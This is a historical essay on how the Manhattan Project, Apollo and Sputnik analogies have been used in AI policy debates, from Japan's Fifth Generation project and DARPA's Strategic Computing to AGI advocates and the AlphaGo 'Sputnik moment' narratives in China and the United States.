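# Manhattan Project and Apollo Rhetoric in AI Policy: A History

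## The Manhattan Project, Apollo and Sputnik, and how their names became political phrases

"Manhattan Project", "Apollo" and "Sputnik moment" are names from twentieth-century American history that politicians, officials, company leaders and commentators now apply to artificial intelligence (AI). A Manhattan Project call is a public demand that a state mount a crash effort on AI, like the one that produced the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1946. A moonshot, named after the Apollo landings, is an expensive, publicly announced effort toward one stated goal, though many speakers use the word for any ambitious project. A Sputnik moment is an event that, according to whoever declares it, shows that a rival is taking or about to take the lead. A demand for national mobilisation usually follows the declaration.

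Two technical terms recur in these appeals. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and how much a speaker is demanding can depend on which definition they use. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### The atomic bomb programme

The bomb programme began in 1939, when the physicists Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt asking the government to look into the military uses of uranium fission. A small exploratory committee followed, but it achieved little until encouraging calculations arrived from Britain. Roosevelt tentatively approved the bomb in January 1942, a month after the United States entered the Second World War, and gave final approval that December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project,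 the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The Army Corps of Engineers ran the work, with uranium enrichment at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, plutonium production at Hanford in Washington State and a design laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. The project tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945, and in August the United States dropped one bomb on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over in 1946.

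Vannevar Bush, the engineer who administered wartime science for Roosevelt, guessed in December 1942 that the Manhattan Project would cost $400 million, but it cost about $2 billion, as the historian Alex Wellerstein recounts in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013). The Congressional Research Service cites a lower first estimate, $148 million for the years to 1944, so the size of the overrun depends on which estimate is used. In its most expensive year, the project took 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) and 1% of federal spending.

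Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into factories. Of the $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945, Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists $1.19 billion for Oak Ridge, $390 million for Hanford and $74 million for Los Alamos. Using the same figures, Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculated that about 80% went to the plants that made fissile material (the enriched uranium and plutonium that explode in a bomb) and 4% to the laboratory that most people picture when they hear the project's name. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed that laboratory, told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

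Congress had no say in the spending during the project. Bush warned Roosevelt that defending a budget request before an appropriations committee would ruin the secrecy, so the early money came from the president's discretionary funds. Officials turned away members who asked questions. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department something close to a blank cheque, although by the account of General Leslie Groves, the project's head, they still did not know what it was for. Most of the roughly 125,000 people working on the project at its peak that June did not know its purpose either. Yet Soviet agents penetrated it deeply. Wellerstein concludes that the secrecy hid the project from the American public and its representatives but not from Stalin, and he suspects that it worked against Germany and Japan mainly because their intelligence services in the United States barely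 functioned.

The project's purpose also changed. American scientists had feared a German bomb and wanted their own as a deterrent. Germany explored the idea but never committed the resources to a production programme. The United States continued its work anyway, and the target became Japan. Scientists at the University of Chicago tried to start a discussion of the change, but the people in charge never took their proposals seriously.

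### Sputnik and Apollo

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik 1, into orbit. It was a 183-pound aluminium sphere with a radio beacon. In *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, Roger Launius thinks that such an unspectacular object probably should not have caused so much alarm. He compares its effect on American opinion to that of Pearl Harbor, and writes that it created an "illusion of a technological gap". Americans had some reason to believe in the gap. The first satellite in their Vanguard programme was to weigh only 3.5 pounds, and in December a Vanguard rocket rose about three feet in front of the press and exploded. But the Army had an American satellite in orbit by the end of January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik.

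The political response lasted much longer than the technical lag. Lyndon Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings in November 1957. Launius thinks Johnson's worry was real, but also notes that it served him well against a Republican president. In July 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower signed the law that created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), and billions of dollars more went into education and research. A commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS suggests, with some irony, that an accurate use of "Sputnik moment" would describe a country that is ahead in a technology and hides this from its own public. That reading is harsh, but it fits Launius's account fairly well. A Sputnik moment depends on what the public believes about a rival, and that belief can change budgets whether or not it is correct.

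Apollo was a response to a second shock, in April 1961. The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April, and a few days later a US-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. President John F. Kennedy asked his advisers for a space programme with dramatic results "in which we could win", as quoted in The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* They settled on a Moon landing, which was hard enough that the Soviet head start in rocketry might not decide who got there first.

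Roosevelt had launched the Manhattan Project in secret, but Kennedy proposed the Moon landing publicly. NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon* reproduces his address to Congress of 25 May 1961, in which he set the goal of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. He put the price of his space proposals as a whole at $531 million in the first year and another seven to nine billion dollars over the next five years. He told members that the judgment was theirs, that going halfway would be worse than not going, and that the country took an extra risk by making the attempt "in full view of the world". Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon on 20 July 1969.

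The Planetary Society puts the cost of Apollo at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973. The Congressional Research Service puts it at $19.4 billion and notes that analysts disagree about which activities belong to the programme. In 1966, its peak year, Apollo took 0.4% of GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project at its height. It also took 2.2% of federal spending, more than double the Manhattan Project's share, because the wartime budget was much larger relative to GDP. Apollo was part of a broader surge in federal research and development spending, which reached almost 2% of GDP in 1964, according to the Congressional Budget Office. NASA reported in its 1973 budget proposal that Apollo had met its objectives and needed no money for the following year, whereas the nuclear weapons complex, after a lull, grew far beyond its wartime size.

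### From events to phrases

Wellerstein searched Google's corpus of American English books for "a Manhattan Project for" and "a new Manhattan Project", phrases that treat the project as a template, and found both rare throughout the Cold War. They became more common only after the fall of the Soviet Union. The count is rough because it leaves out speeches, newspapers and congressional debates, and Wellerstein doesn't explain the timing. Perhaps the name became easier to use as a compliment once the arms race that followed the bomb had ended, though a word count cannot show that. The search dates from 2013, before most of the calls for an AI Manhattan Project.

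The habit was well established by then. In *Do We Want Another Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2012) describes setting up a Google alert for "Manhattan Project" and finding that almost every day someone wanted a new one, for renewable energy, bird flu, autism or fertiliser. A year later his list included AIDS, thorium reactors, cybersecurity, nutritional supplements and protecting the island of Manhattan from rising seas.

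The phrase got furthest in Washington on energy. During the 2008 presidential campaign, the television journalist Tom Brokaw asked Barack Obama and John McCain whether the country should fund a Manhattan-style project on energy or 100,000 garages like those that produced Silicon Valley. Neither really answered, according to *Blow Up the Manhattan Project*, an article in GOOD magazine from the months after the election, but soon members of Congress wanted a Manhattan Project for Detroit and doctors wanted one for health care. In January 2009, a member of the House introduced a bill called the New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence. It provided for a summit, cash prizes and a commission to recommend steps toward complete energy independence within twenty years. It also named seven technical aims, including cheap biofuel, efficient buildings, carbon capture and nuclear fusion. In June,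 an attempt to replace the text of another bill with the text of this one failed by 172 votes to 256.

Merriam-Webster's *A New Meaning of 'Moonshot'* traces the word to horse racing, where in 1936 it meant a runner at long odds. Apollo's success helped reverse that meaning, and politicians who announce a moonshot now expect listeners to hear a promise of results. But not everyone used the word favorably at first. In *Moonshot and Moonshot Solution*, a post to a mailing list on American English, Garson O'Toole (2015) found that *New Scientist* had used "moonshot approach" disapprovingly in 1975 to describe the American scramble for cancer research money.

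After the Soviet Union collapsed, China replaced it as the rival in talk of a "Sputnik moment", before the phrase became common in AI policy. In November 2010 the US energy secretary, Steven Chu, warned that China and other countries were moving to take the lead in wind power, nuclear reactors and high-speed rail. Live Science's *What Exactly Is a 'Sputnik Moment'?* lists Obama and Senator John Kerry among those who used the phrase in the same debate.

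Wellerstein objects to this borrowing partly with a joke about its logic. The original project had no public advocates and could have had none, because Groves's security staff would have silenced anyone who called for an atomic bomb in a newspaper. Calling publicly for a Manhattan Project, he writes, makes about as much sense as "ordering up your own surprise party". The joke has limited force as an argument, as Wellerstein grants, because most callers want the money and the urgency and don't intend to hide anything. His more serious complaint is that they think the project shows a government will succeed if it assembles all the experts, funds every promising line of work and waits three to five years. In 1942 the bomb was a gamble at long odds, and people now treat it as a reliable method because it happened to work. Wellerstein also argues that the project depended on its lack of oversight,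 because a gamble of that size, in the middle of a war, could not have survived an outside audit.

Several historians of the bomb would rather people invoked Apollo than the Manhattan Project. Richard Rhodes, Peter Kuznick and Stephen Schwartz all suggested Apollo to GOOD. Wellerstein thinks it is the more realistic model for a democracy, though he notes that many Americans in the 1960s saw it as costly propaganda. Robert Norris, another nuclear historian, told GOOD that neither programme fits present needs.

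### What an analogy does in a policy argument

The simplest use of a historical analogy is to argue that because a crash programme solved one problem, another will solve a similar one. This works only if the two problems are alike in the respects that made the first programme succeed. In a 2009 report, the Congressional Research Service tested the analogy for energy by comparing funding, perceived threat, clarity of goal and who would use the technology. The Department of Energy spent about $3 billion a year on energy technology, compared with an annual average of $4 billion for the Manhattan Project and $7 billion for Apollo in the same dollars. The more serious differences were in the goals and the customers. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single goal, while energy policy had at least three that could conflict: diversity of supply, commercial viability and protection of the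 environment. The government was also the customer for both the bomb and the Moon rocket, whereas a new energy technology has to find private buyers.

The same doubts apply to AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, lists the standard objections to comparing it with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Private companies dominate AI development, software is hard to detect and monitor, and experts disagree about the risks. Hatz accepts these differences but says they don't make the comparison worthless.

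Her evidence comes from a systematic review of 43 English-language works that focus on AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history. She searched academic databases, preprints and the web, and excluded works that did not engage with an actual nuclear case or theory or that made no recommendations. The 43 works fall into four problem areas: the early development and control of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

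Hatz finds that these works use the nuclear comparison in three ways that do not require AI to be much like a bomb. The first is as a source of concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction into a scheme in which rival states deter one another from seizing AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's systems. The second is as a source of warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected as a device for preserving American superiority. Scholars conclude from this that a rival is unlikely to accept an AI agreement that locks in the other side's lead. Differences between the cases can also be useful as warnings, because they may explain why a policy that worked for uranium will fail for software. The third use is to widen the range of policies that people are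 willing to discuss. Because serious officials in the 1940s proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities, a similar idea for AI computing power is harder to dismiss as absurd.

This is a good defence of nuclear history as a subject of study, but it gives much less support to the slogan. Hatz selected works that engage with a case in some detail and draw lessons from it, which a speech that mentions Los Alamos in one sentence does not do. The works also draw largely on what surrounded the bomb programme: early warnings by physicists, plans for international control, deterrence, treaties, inspections and reactor safety. A call for a Manhattan Project singles out the crash programme itself, and the caller generally does mean transfer, the one use for which close similarity matters. The slogan does resemble the scholarship in widening the range of policies people consider.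 A legislator who says "Manhattan Project" makes an enormous budget sound like something the country has done before and can do again. The phrase can also make secrecy or military control sound normal, whether or not the legislator wants them.

### Four meanings and five questions

People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI want at least four different things. In the capabilities meaning, they want more powerful AI sooner, usually ahead of China. In the security meaning, they want AI research and models guarded against theft, spying and sabotage. In the safety meaning, they want a large effort to make advanced AI controllable and harmless, and in the science meaning, a large effort to apply AI to scientific research. The original project is a better precedent for some of these than for others. The capabilities meaning is modeled on the race against Germany, and the security meaning on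 the fences and compartmentalized work at Los Alamos, although secrets still leaked. The safety meaning takes little from the project except its scale and urgency. Officials considered the bomb's long-term consequences only hurriedly, mostly through a small committee that first met in 1945. The project offers some precedent for the science meaning because it brought eminent physicists together, but their work took only 4% of the budget.

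Because the same words can cover such different plans, the later sections cover five questions about each call. What is the goal? Groves could tell when he had a bomb, and Kennedy's goal specified what would count as success, but there may be no point at which anyone could say that "leadership in AI" had been achieved. Who pays? The Treasury paid for both programmes, while some AI proposals involve public money and others would mainly have the government help private companies spend their own. Who controls the work? The Army ran the bomb project and a civilian agency ran Apollo, but a call for either kind of project may in practice leave the companies in charge.

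The Manhattan Project and Apollo differ most in how secret they were, yet many people who call for such projects use the two names interchangeably. It also matters whether the rival is in fact in the same race. Kennedy's rival, the Soviet Union, was, at least in space. The German bomb programme that prompted the Manhattan Project never got beyond exploration, but the Americans racing against it did not know that when they began.

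## Early calls for a Manhattan Project for AI, from the 1980s to 2020

Governments funded large AI projects decades before anyone in Congress asked for an AI Manhattan Project. In the early 1980s, Americans who wanted a national response to competition from Japan likened that response to the space programme.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American response

In October 1981 the Japanese government announced a ten-year project to develop "Fifth Generation" computers, which would converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, learn, draw inferences and make decisions. The government planned to contribute about $450 million in seed money and expected the participating companies to match or perhaps double it, according to *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984). Edward Feigenbaum was a Stanford computer scientist and AI pioneer, and Pamela McCorduck was a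 science writer. The computing magazine Compute! (1983) described their book as a "call to arms".

The project's institute opened in Tokyo in April 1982. When Feigenbaum and McCorduck visited that August, they found forty researchers in one room with a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and four terminals to a remote machine. The director had insisted that everyone on his staff be under thirty-five. Feigenbaum and McCorduck admitted that most American graduate students would have scorned the place. They still thought Japan's chances were better than they looked, partly because Japan had a national policy for the technology, while the United States, which had pioneered it, "has no such plan", they wrote.

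According to a 1984 newspaper review, *Computers that think in Japanese?*, Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book called for a centrally planned national drive on the scale of the space programme. Their argument resembled those made after Sputnik, with Japan replacing the Soviet Union as the rival. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, began his draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) by observing that Japan had overtaken the Soviet Union as the world's second industrial power. He saw Japan's computing project as one of the country's attempts to stop relying on imported science. Joseph Weizenbaum, a sceptical computer scientist who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, pointed out that Feigenbaum had co-founded two companies that sold AI software.

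Feigenbaum had a technical case. In a late 1983 television episode described in *Computer Chronicles Revisited 24*, he said that AI was leaving the laboratory for practical use, as computing had in the 1940s and 1950s. His example was a diagnostic program at the University of Pittsburgh that covered about 500 diseases. In print, he and McCorduck compared the machines of the day, which Japan meant to improve and mass-produce, to the hand-built cars of 1890. If they were right, the basic invention already existed and most of the remaining work was engineering, which a crash programme can speed up.

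Those who expected Japan to deliver the machines it had promised were wrong. Its Fifth Generation project closed in the first half of the 1990s, having built parallel computers for logic programming but nothing that could converse and learn as the 1981 announcement had described.

The United States had by then tried something similar. In *Strategic Computing* (2002), the historian Alex Roland recounts how the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993 in pursuit of machine intelligence. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured the program, called the Strategic Computing Initiative, as a pyramid with manufacturing infrastructure at the bottom, microelectronics, computer architecture and AI software above it, and machine intelligence at the top. DARPA planned to develop all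 the layers at once and then connect them. The finished machines were meant to run ten billion instructions per second and to see, hear, speak and think like a person.

DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, linked Kahn's plan to President Ronald Reagan's defence build-up and to the worry in Congress about Japan. The programme's supporters claimed that DARPA managed research better than NASA, the National Science Foundation or the Fifth Generation project. Many also said they had acted because the technology was ripe. Roland takes that explanation seriously but also gives weight to the politics of the early 1980s and to the people who packaged and sold the plan.

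The layers never connected, and the programme did not achieve machine intelligence. It did have technical successes that Roland considers remarkable, so its managers dropped the weak components, kept the strong ones, renamed the effort "high performance computing" and replaced the old goal with a list of "grand challenges". NASA could not have changed its goal in this way, because Kennedy had promised a Moon landing by the end of the decade. Strategic Computing was also far smaller than the Manhattan Project, at about $100 million a year, so its failure can't show what a much larger effort would have done. Levin and Maas (2020) nevertheless conclude in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that DARPA misjudged how close it was to machine intelligence.

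### AGI advocates and the missing money

In the 2000s the people asking for a crash programme were mostly outside government. The best known was Ben Goertzel, who ran a small AI company called Novamente. Futurismic's *The AI Manhattan Project* (2007) reported his claim that a crash programme like the wartime one could deliver working general AI within ten years, and added that he probably had a vested interest in saying so. Goertzel, like Feigenbaum before him, said the science was ready and stood to gain commercially from the spending, though that doesn't refute either man's forecast.

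In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", referring to the point at which AI begins to transform the world faster than people can follow. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he told a conference in 2009 that seven years were left, but that the original figure had been ten years "if we really tried". This condition made the forecast hard to test, because if AGI didn't arrive on time, he could say that nobody had really tried. In 2020 he told an interviewer that the field was at a "turning point", and he still regarded money and infrastructure as the only real obstacles, according to Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020).

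In a 2011 interview, Goertzel also coined the term "AGI Sputnik moment" for an event that might bring a surge of funding. LessWrong's *AGI Sputnik Moment* defines it as an impressive demonstration that convinces the public and private organisations that AGI is feasible. The original Sputnik frightened Americans because the Soviet Union had launched it, but Goertzel's version did not depend on a foreign rival. The same LessWrong entry gives IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov, as a Sputnik moment for narrow AI, meaning AI built for a single task.

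### What Etzioni and Brachman meant

The historian of science Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina wrote that calls for a Manhattan Project to develop AI were "thick on the ground" by 2019. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, they named two people who had made the comparison, Oren Etzioni and Ron Brachman. Neither is a good example of someone demanding a crash programme to build AGI.

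Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made his call in "A Manhattan Project for science research", a 2018 opinion article for The Hill, a Washington newspaper. He asked for a renewal of research, with AI as a means to it, so his article belongs with the science meaning of the slogan, which the Energy Department's Genesis Mission later adopted. Martin and Halina put it under the capabilities meaning instead.

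Brachman, who had managed DARPA's AI programmes for three years until 2005, spoke at the agency's sixtieth-anniversary conference in September 2018. The Center for Public Integrity (2018) quotes him as saying that "some gigantic Manhattan Project" would probably be necessary to give an AI system the competence of a three-year-old. He said that the field could already do things such as recognise images in giant databases, but that common sense was still elusive. He was describing how hard the problem was, and gave no budget, deadline or organisation for solving it.

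Brachman had sounded far more confident in June 2002, when DARPA (2002) announced the cognitive-systems initiative he was to lead. The agency wanted machines that could reason, learn from experience, explain themselves and even have imagination. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems*, credit one DARPA programme, the Personalized Assistant that Learns, with producing Apple's Siri. But a voice assistant fell far short of the original ambition, and Brachman's 2018 remark seems to reflect his experience of having tried to achieve it.

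At the same conference, DARPA promised to spend up to $2 billion on AI over five years. The Center for Public Integrity noted that the Manhattan Project had cost about the same in nominal terms, or about $28 billion adjusted for inflation. John Everett, a DARPA official, said in CNNMoney's *The Pentagon is investing $2 billion into artificial intelligence* (2018) that the agency could "accelerate two decades of progress into five years." People associate such promises with the Manhattan Project, but DARPA was funding many small, speculative projects rather than building factories around a few well-understood methods, as Groves had. It already had about 25 AI programmes, and some of the new money would go out in grants of up to $1 million. According to DARPA (2018), recipients had 18 months to show that an idea was feasible.

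### Martin and Halina's five differences in 2026

Martin and Halina's argument does not depend on those two examples. They think people who invoke the Manhattan Project gain authority from its success, and they list five ways AI differs from it. AI has changed enough since 2019 that some of these points are now much weaker than others.

Martin and Halina's most basic objection is that the hard science came before the bomb project. By 1942 physicists had about half a century of atomic and nuclear research behind them, and the project needed very little new nuclear physics. Nobody has a comparable understanding of intelligence in animals or machines. Martin and Halina therefore considered a crash programme for AI a much riskier investment, and the Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing are good evidence for their view. Levin and Maas countered a year later that such differences "need not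 remain true forever".

Since then, company spending has produced large improvements in AI. In The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), the columnist Gautam Mukunda recalls that OpenAI once described its models as good at grade-school mathematics, and three years later announced that they had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Martin and Halina are still right that there is no accepted theory of intelligence, but their inference that heavy spending must wait for one looks much weaker.

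Still, a trend is a less reliable guide than a theory. Physicists in 1942 could work out why enough fissile material in one place would explode, while a company that expects its next model to be better is mostly extrapolating. Mukunda doubts that the extrapolation will hold everywhere. AI has advanced fastest in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, where data is plentiful and errors show up quickly. Cancer research gives slower and messier feedback. He also cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress can continue under those conditions, but each step may take more resources than the last.

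Martin and Halina's point about the goal has held up best. The bomb's designers faced a hard problem with clear parts: separating uranium-235 from the far more common uranium-238, manufacturing plutonium, and finding a way to detonate the bomb. The test in July 1945 showed that it worked. Researchers don't agree on what would count as success for AGI. Advocates of a Manhattan Project for AI can avoid this problem by choosing a narrow task, such as facial recognition or missile guidance, but that leaves many projects with different aims and no single one comparable to the bomb.

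Some people in 2026 have a more definite target, AI that builds its own successors. Mukunda reports Anthropic's statement that its model Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code its engineers merge into their software. A company can track that share, but even 100 percent would not be a clear finish line, because people could still be doing part of the research, such as choosing the problems and judging the results.

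AI also still lacks the Manhattan Project's concentration of experts. Many of the physicists who fled central Europe in the 1930s settled in the United States, and the war allowed the government to recruit nearly everyone with relevant skills for one purpose. AI researchers work for competing companies. Martin and Halina suspected that many people who call for an AI Manhattan Project would be appalled if the state took those researchers from their jobs and isolated them in a secret laboratory. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* makes the related objection that the US government started the bomb project, oversaw all of it and understood the science, none of which is true of AI. Yet the lack of concentrated expertise may matter less than the essay implies. Mukunda concludes that gathering brilliant people was never enough, because Los Alamos took only a small share of the Manhattan Project's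 budget.

AI spending has since outgrown the essay's expectations. Martin and Halina put the Manhattan Project's cost at about $30 billion in 2019 terms, and they thought that only a wealthy state could concentrate so much on one technical project, probably only in wartime. Their peacetime example was the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993 when its cost had reached $12 billion. They accepted that the whole world might spend as much on AI as the United States had spent on the bomb, but over several decades. By Mukunda's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect about $760 billion in capital spending in 2026 alone. Some of that would have happened without AI, and four rival companies are not one coordinated project. Even so, the total is about twenty-five times Martin and Halina's figure for the Manhattan Project. Anyone who calls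 for a Manhattan Project today because AI lacks money has to explain what public funds would add.

The last difference was that Allied scientists feared Germany had a head start on the bomb. Martin and Halina wrote in 2019 that worries about AI were not on that scale, but that claim is harder to make now. In November 2026 Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. The same month the blogger jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, noted that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected an "intelligence explosion" to begin in 2027, with AI systems designing ever better successors.

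Urgency of this sort does not automatically support a crash programme. Fear of a German bomb was a reason to build an American one quickly. A person who fears that China will get powerful AI first can argue the same way, but a person who fears the AI itself has a reason to slow down. The forecast led jefftk to go to a protest. Martin and Halina were wrong if they thought AI could never frighten people as much as the German bomb did, but fear in 2026 gives people reasons both to speed up and to slow down, so it is less useful to a crash programme than fear of the German bomb was to the Manhattan Project.

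### The likeness, and a duller comparison

Martin and Halina accept one strong resemblance between the Manhattan Project and AI research. People call the Manhattan Project a success because it produced working bombs, but the scientists who built them had little say in what happened next. In the Franck Report, a group of physicists at the University of Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb militarily. They predicted an arms race, greater international tension and difficulty with international control, but the government used it anyway. Martin and Halina expect AI researchers to have no more influence, because those who already hold power will decide how to use what the researchers make.

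This is persuasive as far as it goes, although in 2026 the people in charge include company executives as well as officials. The Chicago physicists feared what a government would do with a weapon that worked as designed. The mathematician I. J. Good, whose 1964 paper jefftk was rereading, called an ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." If it is not docile enough, officials and executives could lose control along with the scientists, a possibility the Chicago physicists did not face.

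Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as an alternative to the bomb. The grid began in the private sector and grew piecemeal while people argued over its form and who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work at a large scale. They admit that the comparison lacks flair. It describes the ownership of AI in 2026, and the disputes over regulating it, better than the Manhattan Project does. It is less convincing on speed, because the grid joined existing systems gradually, while OpenAI's claims went from school arithmetic to Navier–Stokes in three years.

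## "Sputnik moments" in AI, from AlphaGo to DeepSeek

People who declare a Sputnik moment are claiming that a foreign rival has publicly done something impressive, that their own country has fallen behind or soon will, and that it must mobilise in response. Some of these claims can be true when others are false. In 1957, the Soviet Union had launched a satellite, but Americans exaggerated how far behind they were.

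Gregory Allen observed in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, a commentary from late 2017, that Americans learned from Sputnik both that rocketry was a critical technology and that they were behind in it. A country can be behind in a technology without caring, and in the case of AI, learning that the technology was important may have mattered more than learning where the country ranked.

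### AlphaGo as China's Sputnik moment

DeepMind, a British company that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In March 2016 the program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. In May 2017 it won all three games against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, China. On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the national cabinet, released a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

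The New York Times covered the release, and AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017) reprinted the story. Two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told the newspaper that Lee Sedol's defeat profoundly affected the country's politicians. The newspaper paraphrased them, describing the defeat as "a sort of Sputnik moment" that opened the way for new funding, so it isn't clear whether the professors or the reporters made the comparison first.

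The qualification "a sort of" soon disappeared. Three days later, Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017) reported that the "Go debacle has led China to a Sputnik moment", citing only the Times. By early August, an article on the website of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called AlphaGo "the second Sputnik", again based on the two professors' account (CNAS, 2017). Quartz was more careful and wrote only that the Go defeats had played a role in China's ambitions.

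Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist in Beijing, gave the story its best-known form in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. Lee writes that more than 280 million people in China watched AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol and that the country caught "artificial-intelligence fever" overnight. He adds that the excitement "didn't quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik", a reservation that people who cite him tend to leave out. *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, a Belfer Center essay by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and a co-author, describes the defeat as a jolt as dramatic as the Soviet launch. Citing Lee's book, it traces China's AI effort to President Xi Jinping's personal reaction. The essay dates the match against Lee Sedol to 2016 in one passage and 2017 in another.

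Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of Chinese AI, called AlphaGo's first match, in 2016, a watershed "because it was broadcast all throughout China", according to Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race*. The second match, against Ke Jie, is a weaker example of a Sputnik moment because the Chinese authorities blocked live video of it at the last minute, which a government hoping to rouse its public would hardly have done. If Ke Jie's defeat changed any minds in Beijing, they were probably those of officials and researchers, many of whom were in the hall.

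People in China also believed, correctly, that they were behind, but they were less alarmed than Americans had been in 1957. MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future* describes a Go teacher in Wuzhen who had once feared that AI would kill the game. After Ke Jie lost, he said he was indifferent to the results and was thinking about how to use AI in his teaching. *Is China Outsmarting America in A.I.?* (Mozur and Markoff, 27 May 2017) reported that experts widely believed China to be only a step behind the United States. So China had a modest lag to make up in a field where its companies were already strong.

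AlphaGo's role in causing the mobilisation is harder to establish, because China had begun planning for AI before either match. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) lists the relevant documents. In July 2015, eight months before the Lee Sedol match, the State Council issued an "Internet+" plan that called for new services using AI and for strong AI companies. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, followed with a three-year AI plan in May 2016. Because this was only two months after the first match, officials had probably started drafting the plan earlier, though AlphaGo may have sped up their work. In February 2017 the same agency said it would fund a national deep-learning laboratory led by the search company Baidu, as Quartz noted.

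According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the Chinese government completed the text of its national plan on 8 July 2017, about six weeks after Ke Jie's last game against AlphaGo. Officials could hardly have conceived a plan with targets out to 2030, and agreed it across ministries, in that time. They could have done so in the sixteen months after the Lee Sedol match, which was the one the two professors had stressed.

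New America objects more broadly that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had invested heavily in AI well before the plan, and that when the government named them to a "national team", it gave them tasks they were already working on. On this account, the state was following private investment and was keen to take credit for it. A Sputnik story suits such a government because it makes its late entry look like a deliberate choice. The story also suited the people who told it, because the professors had helped with the plan and Lee's fund invested in Chinese AI start-ups.

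Still, the earlier documents don't prove that AlphaGo was unimportant. Beijing had also announced national campaigns for the "internet of things" in 2008 and big data in 2013, and both petered out, according to New America. The mention of AI in a 2015 plan therefore shows only that it was one of many technologies officials planned to promote. An AlphaGo match that 280 million people watched is a good candidate for what made it a top priority. The evidence supports the view that AlphaGo raised the priority of a policy already under way, but not the stronger claim, which American writers in particular came to repeat, that it set off China's drive for AI.

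### Schmidt and Work bring the phrase back to America

Within four months, the plan that was supposedly China's response to its own Sputnik moment had become a Sputnik moment for the United States. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and chair of a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation, spoke at a Washington conference on AI and security. In the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he recalls how Sputnik led to NASA and then says, "This is that moment."

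Schmidt told the audience that he had read China's strategy and that it was simple: China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. This overstated the 2025 goal, which was to achieve breakthroughs in selected areas of AI, according to the report that AI Business reprinted. A month later Allen repeated the overstatement, writing that China had announced it would lead the world in AI technology by 2025.

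China had published a document rather than performed a feat, and the most famous AI demonstration of the period belonged to Schmidt's own company. Schmidt also thought the United States was still ahead. When an audience member asked about the next five years, he said he expected the American lead to last that long, with the two countries at about the same level by the end. He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then. Of the claims that make up a Sputnik moment, he made only the demand for mobilisation, which he supported with a forecast.

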